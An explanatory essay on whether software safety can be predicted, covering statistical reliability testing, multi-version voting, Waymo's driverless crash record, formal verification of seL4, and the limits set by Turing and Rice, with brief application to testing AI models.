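# Whether Engineering and Scientific Principles Can Predict the Safety of Software

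## What predicting the safety of software means

Predicting the safety of software means forecasting, before people depend on a program, whether it will do something harmful and how often. Engineers in older fields routinely make such forecasts. For example, they use physics to work out whether a bridge will stand before they build it. Computer scientists have argued since at least the 1980s about whether something similar is possible for software. The argument has reopened with AI models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions.

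### Beams and programs

Take a steel beam five metres long, resting on a support at each end, with a load of 20 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of two tonnes) hanging from its middle. The bending moment at the middle, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam, is the load times the length divided by four: 20 × 5 / 4 = 25 kilonewton-metres. Divide that by the section modulus, a number that depends only on the shape of the cross-section and is 200 cubic centimetres here, and the result is the greatest stress in the steel, 125 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 250. The beam therefore has a safety factor of two, and the engineer knows it before anyone has rolled the steel. (The beam's own weight and the risk of sideways buckling call for further sums of the same sort.)

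Testing plays a modest part in this. Stress and sag grow in proportion to the load, so if the beam sags by the calculated amount under 10 kilonewtons and again under 20, engineers don't need to test it at 13 or 17.4. David Parnas (1985) explained the general principle in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. A system that continuous functions describe "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. This holds only within the normal operating range. Sag is no longer proportional to load past the yield point, and a main purpose of testing is to confirm that the parts stay below that point.

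A program does not have to behave like this. Suppose a few lines of code add one to a counter a hundred times a second and shut off a generator if the counter ever reads below zero. A common type of 32-bit counter can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647, and adding one more makes it wrap round to −2,147,483,648. The generator therefore runs normally at every value up to the limit and shuts off at the next step.

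Airliners have flown with a similar fault. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation published a safety rule for all Boeing 787s because an aircraft that had been powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current electricity. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow, putting all the units into failsafe mode at the same time. This matches the imaginary counter above, since 2,147,483,647 hundredths of a second is 248.55 days. Even a 247-day test would not have revealed the fault.

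Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, gave three reasons in 1993 why a software designer cannot plan for a given reliability as a mechanical engineer can. The first is that software failures come from design faults. Engineers have long records of how fast metal fatigues, but code does not wear out. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) called software "pure design" because each of its failures results from somebody's intellectual mistake. The theory that predicts hardware reliability from random component breakdowns does not cover such mistakes. The second reason is novelty. Software teams reuse proven designs less than other engineers do, and they also take on jobs that nobody could do before, such as keeping an aerodynamically unstable aircraft under control or running trains closer together. The third reason is that the mapping from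 inputs to outputs is discontinuous, so a good result on one input does not guarantee a good result on a nearby one.

The first two reasons are differences of degree. A new type of bridge can also have design mistakes, and Littlewood noted that as physical components improved, design faults came to matter more in hardware too. Discontinuity is a more fundamental difference, and Parnas had already based an argument about weapons on it. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

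Parnas compared software with the kinds of machine that engineers had learned to make reliable. They can check continuous systems with calculus and a few tests, and digital devices with few states by testing every state. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but its makers assemble it from many copies of small circuits and can test each small circuit exhaustively. Software is neither continuous nor repetitive, and it has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repetitive parts of a computer. Even a program that only reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. The remaining option was mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous functions, but Parnas judged it far from able to cope with even small software systems. Proof tools have since improved considerably. Missile defence was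 harder still, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for, or repair it during that war.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, answered Parnas directly. They pointed out that branching is what usually breaks continuity, because an "if" in the code can send two nearly equal inputs down different paths. But a program with branches can still be continuous if both paths give the same result where it switches between them. The absolute-value function switches from −x to x at zero, where both give zero. Sorting algorithms have many branches, but if every number in a list shifts by at most one, every number in the sorted list also shifts by at most one. In a route-finding program, small changes in road lengths change the *length* of the shortest route only slightly, but they can change which route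 is shortest.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also distinguished plain continuity from a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A program that computes eˣ is continuous but can still magnify a small error enormously. The beam has the stronger property, so a few tests can stand for all the loads between them. Chaudhuri and colleagues granted that complete software systems are rarely continuous. This supports Parnas's claim about whole systems, but the claim was too sweeping because engineers can show that some parts of those systems are as well-behaved as a beam.

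### Faults, failures and four claims

The Boeing case also shows why engineers distinguish faults from failures. A *fault* is a defect in a system's requirements, design or implementation, and it may never cause trouble. A *failure* is an occasion on which the system departs from its required behaviour. The 787's fault was present from the day the software was installed, but it could cause a failure only after 248 days of continuous power. The *failure rate* is how often failures occur, per hour of operation or per demand. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as when a reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down. Many failures harm nobody, and a *safety-relevant property* is one that affects whether a system causes harm, such as how often it fails dangerously.

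A program's failure rate always depends on how the program is used. Littlewood traced the uncertainty to two sources, not knowing which inputs will make the program fail and not knowing which inputs it will receive. The second is why a prediction needs an *operational profile*, the inputs a system will meet in use together with their relative frequencies. For example, a 787 that its crew switches off every week will never suffer from the counter, but the same software will fail at a predictable time in an aircraft that is always under power.

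John Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) gives a formula relating faults to failures. The probability that a system fails on a given demand equals the probability that it has a fault, times the probability that it fails if it has one. Rushby observed that early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that faults were present, setting the first factor to one and requiring enough tests to show that the second was below one in a thousand. Had they accepted 90 per cent confidence that the system was free of faults, tests good enough to show one in a hundred would have yielded the same overall figure at much lower cost. A full treatment needs more care about what kind of probability each factor is. Under the formula, any confidence gained by reasoning about a design reduces the testing still needed.

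What would it take to be free of faults? Rushby broke the question into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer really wants.
2. The written assumptions about the world are true.
3. If those assumptions hold, a system that meets the specification will also meet the requirements.
4. The implementation does what the specification demands, again if the assumptions hold.

Requirements state the effect the system should have on the world. The *specification* states precisely what the system itself must or must never do, and the implementation is the finished code. Rushby counts a breach of any of the four claims as a fault, so a false assumption is a fault just as a coding error is.

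Claim 1 compares a document with what some person or institution wants, and claim 2 compares a document with the world. Engineers cannot prove either claim and must rely on interviews, measurement and experience. They call this work validation ("are we building the right system?"). Claims 3 and 4 each compare one document with another. If the documents are exact enough, engineers can use logic to prove or disprove these claims, and a computer can do part of the work. They call this verification ("are we building the system right?").

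The two repairs to the 787 illustrate that distinction. The first, an order in 2015, required airlines to cut the power at regular intervals, which changed how people used the aircraft but left the fault in the code. If the designers had assumed that somebody would switch the aircraft off at least once in eight months, claim 2 was false until this order made it true. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then required new software for the generator controls to address the fault itself.

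The line is less clear than the list suggests. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) singles out the step from requirement to specification, Rushby's claim 3, as particularly hard, because the requirement is in the language of the world, the specification is in the language of the machine, and somebody has to understand both to compare them. Much of what people expect of a system also never gets into a requirement, because it is expert habit or too obvious to mention. It can also be unclear what counts as the implementation. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw, the firm had validated its last release of code in February and sent out only data that night.

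Several industries combine all these judgements in a *safety case*, also called an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *defeater* is a doubt or new fact that would undermine a step in that argument.

### One in a billion

What counts as safe enough depends on the industry. The best-known figure comes from aviation. US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this at about one occurrence, on average, per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), or 114,000 years of continuous flight.

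British regulators derived this number, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, from estimates and assumptions rather than direct measurement while certifying Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all system-related catastrophes. Checking a design against that total would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, so they instead assumed that there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹. The JAA, the joint body of European regulators, set out the same derivation in *System Design and Analysis* and acknowledged that the hundred conditions had been assumed "arbitrarily".

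The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time, and is weaker than people often suppose. Rushby reported that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. If those flights averaged two hours, a condition exactly at the limit would have had about a 12 per cent chance of occurring somewhere in the fleet, and a hundred such conditions would together have produced about a dozen catastrophes. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It treats them as an aid to judgement, alongside the older rule that no single failure, however unlikely, may lead to catastrophe.

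Software fits this scheme badly. The European regulators held that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in finished software, and they referred software to a separate standard, DO-178. The FAA likewise accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process. By Rushby's count, the current version of the standard requires the most critical software to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them checked by people independent of the developers. All 71 bear on claims 3 and 4, but meeting them does not establish the figure of 10⁻⁹. To reach that figure on the pessimistic assumption that faulty software will certainly fail, Rushby's formula would require 99.9999999 per cent confidence that the software has no fault. He called this "completely implausible", and testing cannot provide such confidence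 in any practicable time. Airliners have a good safety record, but nobody calculated it in advance from the code.

### Models that nobody wrote

CrowdStrike's engineers knew what their configuration file was for, but the developers of a large language model can tell almost nothing from its code about how it will answer. The code is short, and the answers depend on a file of billions of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers little by little until the model does well at a simple task such as predicting the next word of a text. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike in older engineering, developers do not build such a model line by line to a full specification of its behaviour, and they discover what it can do after they have trained it.

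This leaves claims 3 and 4 in Rushby's scheme without one of their documents. Some developers write down how a chatbot should behave, but a text in ordinary English is a requirement, and a model cannot be proved to satisfy it. There is also no design to inspect, in the sense of a record of what each part is for. The developer can read every number in the implementation and still not know why the model does what it does.

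Once training has ended, a network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, and in 2017 Rushby reported some success at formally verifying how networks respond to small changes in an image. Shaw therefore goes a little too far in concluding that any assurance about generative AI's results can only be probabilistic because the technology rests on statistics and not on formal reasoning. But there is no mathematical definition of "pedestrian" or "harmful advice" to prove things about. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks share the beam's other advantage, which is that its behavior changes gently between one tested case and the next.

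### Three kinds of support

The engineer had three reasons to be confident in the beam. The stress followed by *deduction* from the load and the shape. The strength of the steel was a *scientific regularity*, meaning that people have measured many samples of the same grade, understand why they agree, and expect the next one to agree too. The load test added an *observed record* of this particular beam. A deduction is only as reliable as its premises, a regularity may not hold outside the range in which people have studied it, and a record is evidence only about conditions like those it was made under. A *principle-based prediction* is a forecast that draws on a theory, a design or a proof, and not only on past observations of the same behaviour. For software, people disagree about how much deduction and regularity can contribute to such predictions, and for which properties.

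Some reliability researchers hold that only statistical testing can yield a failure rate. Advocates of formal verification rely on machine-checked proofs, in which a computer program has verified every step. Others rely on understanding the design, or would calculate the consequences of a system's actions from a world model, a mathematical description of its surroundings. Some researchers who study AI models use scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's average error to its size, data or training compute. Others use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sceptics reply that hidden assumptions can invalidate any of these methods.

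## The view that only testing gives a failure rate

Statistical testing can estimate a program's failure probability even if the program is as discontinuous as Parnas feared. Testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, run the program on each one and count the failures. If the program fails on 30 inputs out of 10,000, its failure probability in that kind of use is about 0.3 per cent, whatever its internal structure. Pollsters similarly estimate a party's share of the vote without a theory of why people vote as they do. Testers do not use the result on one input to predict the result on a similar one, so the program does not have to behave as smoothly as a beam.

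A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, but the timing of failures is still uncertain because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Littlewood (2000) argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the only direct way to measure reliability is to watch a system in real or realistically simulated operation, and rated every other kind of evidence as weaker. Good development practice is necessary, but few organisations have recorded how reliable the resulting programs were, and even a good average would leave doubt about the next program. Expert judgement has a mixed record. The engineers who vouched for recent airliners were right, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996.

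On the strictest version of this view, a failure rate is only an opinion unless it comes from counting failures in tests. Littlewood was slightly less strict, and allowed testers to combine their counts with well-founded prior confidence in a design.

### What a clean run is worth

Good safety-critical programs seldom fail under test, so testers usually have to draw a conclusion from no failures at all. Suppose that a program fails on each randomly drawn input with the same probability *p*, independently of what happened before. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

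(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure probability were above 3/*n*, the failure-free run would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of occurring. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. According to the table in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), a protection system must handle 3,000 demands without failure to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands with 95 per cent confidence, and 4,600 to support it with 99 per cent confidence.

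Now take an AI model. A developer puts a million representative requests to a chatbot and finds no dangerous answer. The upper limit is three per million. If the public then sends a billion requests, the test has not excluded as many as 3,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be zero, but a million clean tests cannot distinguish zero from 3,000. Bringing the limit down to one per billion would take three billion clean tests, and a single dangerous answer among the original million would have raised it to about 4.7 per million. (Some researchers try to forecast failures too rare to appear in the sample, which requires a further assumption about how the rare cases relate to the common ones.)

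Littlewood also gave a rule, derived with Strigini in 1993, for systems that run continuously. A system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has about even odds of running for another *t*₀. The derivation starts with no preference among possible failure rates. After *t*₀ clean hours, each rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates count for much less. The chance of surviving *t* more hours at rate λ is e^(−λ*t*), and averaging this over the weights gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. For a 99 per cent chance of getting through a period without failure, the clean test must last 99 times as long as the period. A thousand hours of clean testing therefore gives little assurance that a control system will run for twenty years without failure.

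### A million years in the laboratory

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their model, a control program reads *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with a constant probability *p*, so the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), or very nearly 1 − e^(−*Ktp*). Components that break down at random follow the same formula, so the standard statistics of life testing also apply to the program.

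Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets it fails once in ten billion hours on average, so a laboratory running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. The wait would be 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the program meets the target, a tester would have to run it without a failure for about three times the expected wait for a first failure.

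Testing is more feasible for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli kept the same target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. At ten inputs a second the testing would take over a million years, but at one input a month it would take 16 days. They thought this was of little use for flight control, where nobody can slow the inputs down. The difference matters a good deal for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which rarely has to act and has a less demanding target. Littlewood reported that engineers at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, ran a test of roughly the size needed to show, with 99 per cent confidence, no more than one failure in ten thousand demands, which takes 46,000 demands without a failure.

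If a program is small enough, testers can try every possible input and need no statistics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, described a control algorithm of this size. Its inputs, three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, have 2²⁷ combinations (about 134 million), and an ordinary 32-core machine could run all of them within a day.

### Extrapolating from repairs

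Testers usually repair each fault they find and keep testing, and the program tends to fail less often as they do. A *reliability growth model* is a curve they fit to this trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is. It is attractive because it uses the whole debugging history, whereas a clean-run calculation uses only the time since the last change.

Butler and Finelli tried such a model on data from an earlier experiment. Testers had removed six faults from a program called A1, reducing its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.00077. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. The aircraft target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. Before the 23rd repair, the program would fail only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second, testers would need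 about 340,000 years to find the fault. For the five other programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates optimistically assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues for another seventeen.

Real debugging tends to go more slowly than a steady division by four. Littlewood published figures for a command and control system in which testers had recorded 130 failures:

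| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Test time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the testers spent nearly twelve times as long to make the program less than four times as reliable. Littlewood saw the same pattern in every data set that his research centre had analysed. He attributed it to differences in how often faults cause trouble. Testers find the frequent ones early, and removing them makes the program much more reliable. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one makes less difference.

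Some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood drew on Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, which covered nine products. In each product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter a particular one of these faults, but with 5,000 machines in use, somebody would encounter it about once a year. Removing one such fault hardly improves the failure rate, and there may be a great many of them.

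Littlewood's most serious objection to growth models applies even when the target is modest. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault might be. His cautious remedy was to treat the repaired program as new and count clean runs again from zero. The tester then can't use the growth curve and has only the 3/*n* bound, where *n* is the number of clean runs since the repair.

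### Voting among versions

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by using several components that each fail moderately often. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software, by having separate teams write versions of a program to one specification and taking the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If they fail independently, each with probability *p*, this happens with a probability of about 3*p*². Butler and Finelli took *p* to be one in a million, a figure that testers can establish. The system would then fail on about three inputs per trillion or, at one input a second, about once in a hundred million hours, and nobody would have to test it for that long. Without the assumption of independence, however, the system's failure probability could be anywhere between zero and one in a hundred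 for each hour.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

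Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases. In two of them, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Programs from both universities contained shared mistakes, so a shared teacher cannot explain them. Critics could object that the programmers were students and that the longest program had only about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson answered the first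 objection by noting that their most experienced real-time programmer had also made several of the shared mistakes. They accepted that the result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that voting is useless.

Littlewood added that programs written by completely separate teams would still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails at random on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. The true figure is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher, because one input in a hundred is hard and both versions fail on one in a hundred of those.

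Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot measure the dependence between versions and correct for it at the failure rates that matter. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program. Littlewood acknowledged that the experiments show voting helps, but nobody can tell by how much in a particular case.

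The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again, now that language models have made code cheap to write. This removes the old objection about cost, but not the objection that different versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Versions written by the same model, or by models trained on much the same text, could easily share more mistakes than the students' versions did.

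### When a test counts

The 3/*n* limit requires no theory of the program, but it holds only if the test meets several conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because engineers kept failing to check them. Typically, a client brings an assessor the logs of a hundred million failure-free hours of some operating system and wants to put that number straight into the formula. The formula applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as those in the logs, and Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show this for an operating system.

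Ladkin and Littlewood insisted that future inputs follow exactly the same pattern as the old ones. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The maker's logs will not contain that combination. If it occasionally turns up in a customer's plant, the program will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the logs. A slightly weaker requirement is that at most a fraction *d* of future inputs fall outside the old pattern, in which case the failure probability can rise by at most *d*. But a claim of one in a million then needs an operational profile that is accurate to about one part in a million, which in practice is close to what Ladkin and Littlewood demanded. Such accuracy seems unachievable for a public chatbot, because its users change their habits from month to month,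 and some deliberately search for requests that produce bad answers and then share what they find.

A person or another program must also judge every result correctly. Knight and Leveson used their reference program for this, and Ashmore's team used an executable version of the specification. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests a second on each processor core with judging, and about a million without it. Looking back over twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests practical, and that the remaining doubt was about the test equipment and the judge. For an AI model, the judge is often a person or another model. If the judge catches only half of the dangerous answers, a million tests with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above 6,000 per billion, instead of above 3,000. If it never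 catches some kind of dangerous answer, the test places no limit on how often that kind occurs.

The system and its surroundings must also stay the same, and each test must start afresh. A thousand one-day tests of the Boeing 787's generator software, each with a restart, would have added up to 24,000 hours without a failure and not revealed the counter fault. Ladkin and Littlewood solve this by treating everything that enters a program between one restart and the next as a single long input. By that standard, one test of a chatbot is a whole conversation, not a single question. The surroundings can also matter in ways that nobody suspects. Developers once assured assessors that their software did not use satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

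### The driverless taxi record

In 2016 the case against relying on road tests for driverless cars looked as strong as the case against relying on tests for flight software. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The smallest of these figures comes from the 3/*n* rule. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explained that the cars would have to drive that distance without a single death. According to Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles and that even 10 million would not be enough.

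By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. At the average human rate, the cars would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or a death over that distance. They had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury. The counts include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit, whoever was to blame.

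This is the company's own analysis, although it uses crash reports that the law requires and methods that have passed peer review. An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives it some support. It found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. No plausible error in the benchmark would eliminate differences this large. Counting has therefore worked for injuries on city streets, without a theory of how the cars' software makes its decisions.

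To match the operational profile, Waymo adjusts the human crash figures to the districts where its cars drive. A national average would have been misleading, because human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because the records of human mileage do not include it.

The record is still too short to compare death rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American death rate since 2014 as 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in three or four deaths. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have roughly one chance in seven of causing one death or none over that distance, so even a very low count would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes motorways and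 country roads. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles. The distance now almost equals RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million.

The comparison has other, less obvious gaps. There were 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison leaves out motorways, where the cars have driven too little, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. It also pools every version of the software that has carried passengers. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the count would restart at each new version. Waymo replies that dividing up the miles would leave too few in each part to measure anything.

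The miles also came too late to inform the decision to put the cars on the road. Kalra and Paddock had warned that no developer could drive such distances before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers. Waymo describes the crash record as a check after the fact and relies on a safety case before each new version of the software goes into service.

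## The view that program behaviour can be proved

Advocates of formal verification want to know how a program will behave on every input before anyone runs it, whereas Waymo could count crashes only after its cars were on the road. They treat a program as a mathematical object. The programming language fixes the effect of each instruction, so the program's text determines what it will do on any input, and people can deduce this much as they deduce the properties of a triangle. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct, Turing in 1948, by a method that Robert Floyd generalized in 1967.

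### A proof about five lines of code

The program below divides one whole number, *a*, by another, *b*, using repeated subtraction. When it stops, *q* should hold the quotient and *r* the remainder.

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

A *precondition* is what must be true before the program starts, here that *a* is at least 0 and *b* is at least 1. A *postcondition* is what must be true when the program stops, here that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than *b*. For example, dividing 17 by 5 should give *q* = 3 and *r* = 2, and 17 = 3 × 5 + 2.

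The loop is the difficult part, because it may run twice or two billion times. Floyd's method deals with it by means of a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The invariant here is that *a* = *q* × *b* + *r* and *r* is at least 0. The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, *q* is 0 and *r* is *a*. The invariant holds because *a* = 0 × *b* + *a*, and *a* is at least 0.
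2. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more, which happens only if *r* is at least *b*. The new remainder, *r* − *b*, is still at least 0. The new quotient is *q* + 1, and (*q* + 1) × *b* + (*r* − *b*) equals *q* × *b* + *r*, which is still *a*.
3. The loop stops only when *r* is less than *b*. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.
4. Each pass lowers *r* by at least 1, and *r* never falls below 0, so the loop must stop.

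The theorem is that for every *a* of at least 0 and every *b* of at least 1, the program stops with values of *q* and *r* that satisfy the postcondition. For signed 32-bit integers, this covers about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs, far too many to test. It does not cover *b* = 0, for which the loop runs forever. It also does not limit how long the program takes. Dividing two billion by one, for example, takes two billion passes through the loop.

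The proof assumed that numbers can be arbitrarily large. On a 32-bit machine, somebody must also show that no value exceeds what 32 bits can hold, which is easy here because *q* and *r* never exceed *a*. The same check fails for the counter that shut off the imaginary generator. The invariant there would have to be that the counter is never negative, but adding one to the largest possible value makes it negative. Anyone who tried to prove that program safe would have found the fault without running a machine for 248 days. They could have completed the proof only by adding a precondition that somebody restarts the machine before the counter overflows.

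### A verified operating-system kernel

In 1985 Parnas thought that logic was far from able to handle even small software systems. The best-known evidence that this has changed is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of the memory and hardware. In 2009 the seL4 team completed a proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification, an abstract model that defines the result of every operation the kernel can perform. The proof pairs each state of the C program with a state of the model and shows that every operation preserves the pairing, so the pairing serves the same purpose as a loop invariant.

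People make mistakes when checking arguments of this length, so the team wrote the proof for Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. According to the seL4 website, the theorem rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows and memory leaks. The team later proved that the specification implies certain security properties. They also proved that, on some processors, the compiled binary code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler there.

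These proofs took a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that the seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its main proofs have about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. For CompCert, a verified C compiler, the ratio is a little over five. One study of large verification projects, including seL4, suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement to prove, so a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Changing the code can also mean repairing the proofs, which took about a person-year when the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel.

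The proof establishes Rushby's fourth claim, that the implementation does what the specification demands, but only if certain assumptions about the world are true. The developers list these in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation tables correctly.
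- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly.
- The developers have identified every condition that the kernel must meet for its own use of memory to behave normally. Isabelle cannot check that they have not forgotten one.
- No other device writes directly to memory, or any that does behaves properly.
- For the theorem that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can escape.

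The developers know that the last assumption is false, because one program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long operations take. The theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model. Even so, the list is a considerable gain, since reviewers can concentrate on a few specific doubts instead of thousands of lines of code. Testing has not disappeared either. Gerwin Klein, a member of the seL4 team, told Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, that they still test the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations and whether its interface is what they intended. (Researchers have found faults in CompCert as well, in the parts that nobody had verified.)

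### No checker for every program

Turing's work of 1936 implies that no tool can take any program and any safety property and always correctly determine whether the program has that property. Suppose that a checker could always determine whether a given program will ever shut off the generator. Somebody could then write a program that contains the checker and runs it on a copy of the program's own text. The program does nothing if the result is "it will shut off the generator" and shuts off the generator if the result is "it never will", so the checker is wrong in both cases.

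Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the same limit applies to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that no program has. Real computers have finite memory, which removes the limit in principle but seldom in practice. Ten 32-bit variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations of values, and Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components.

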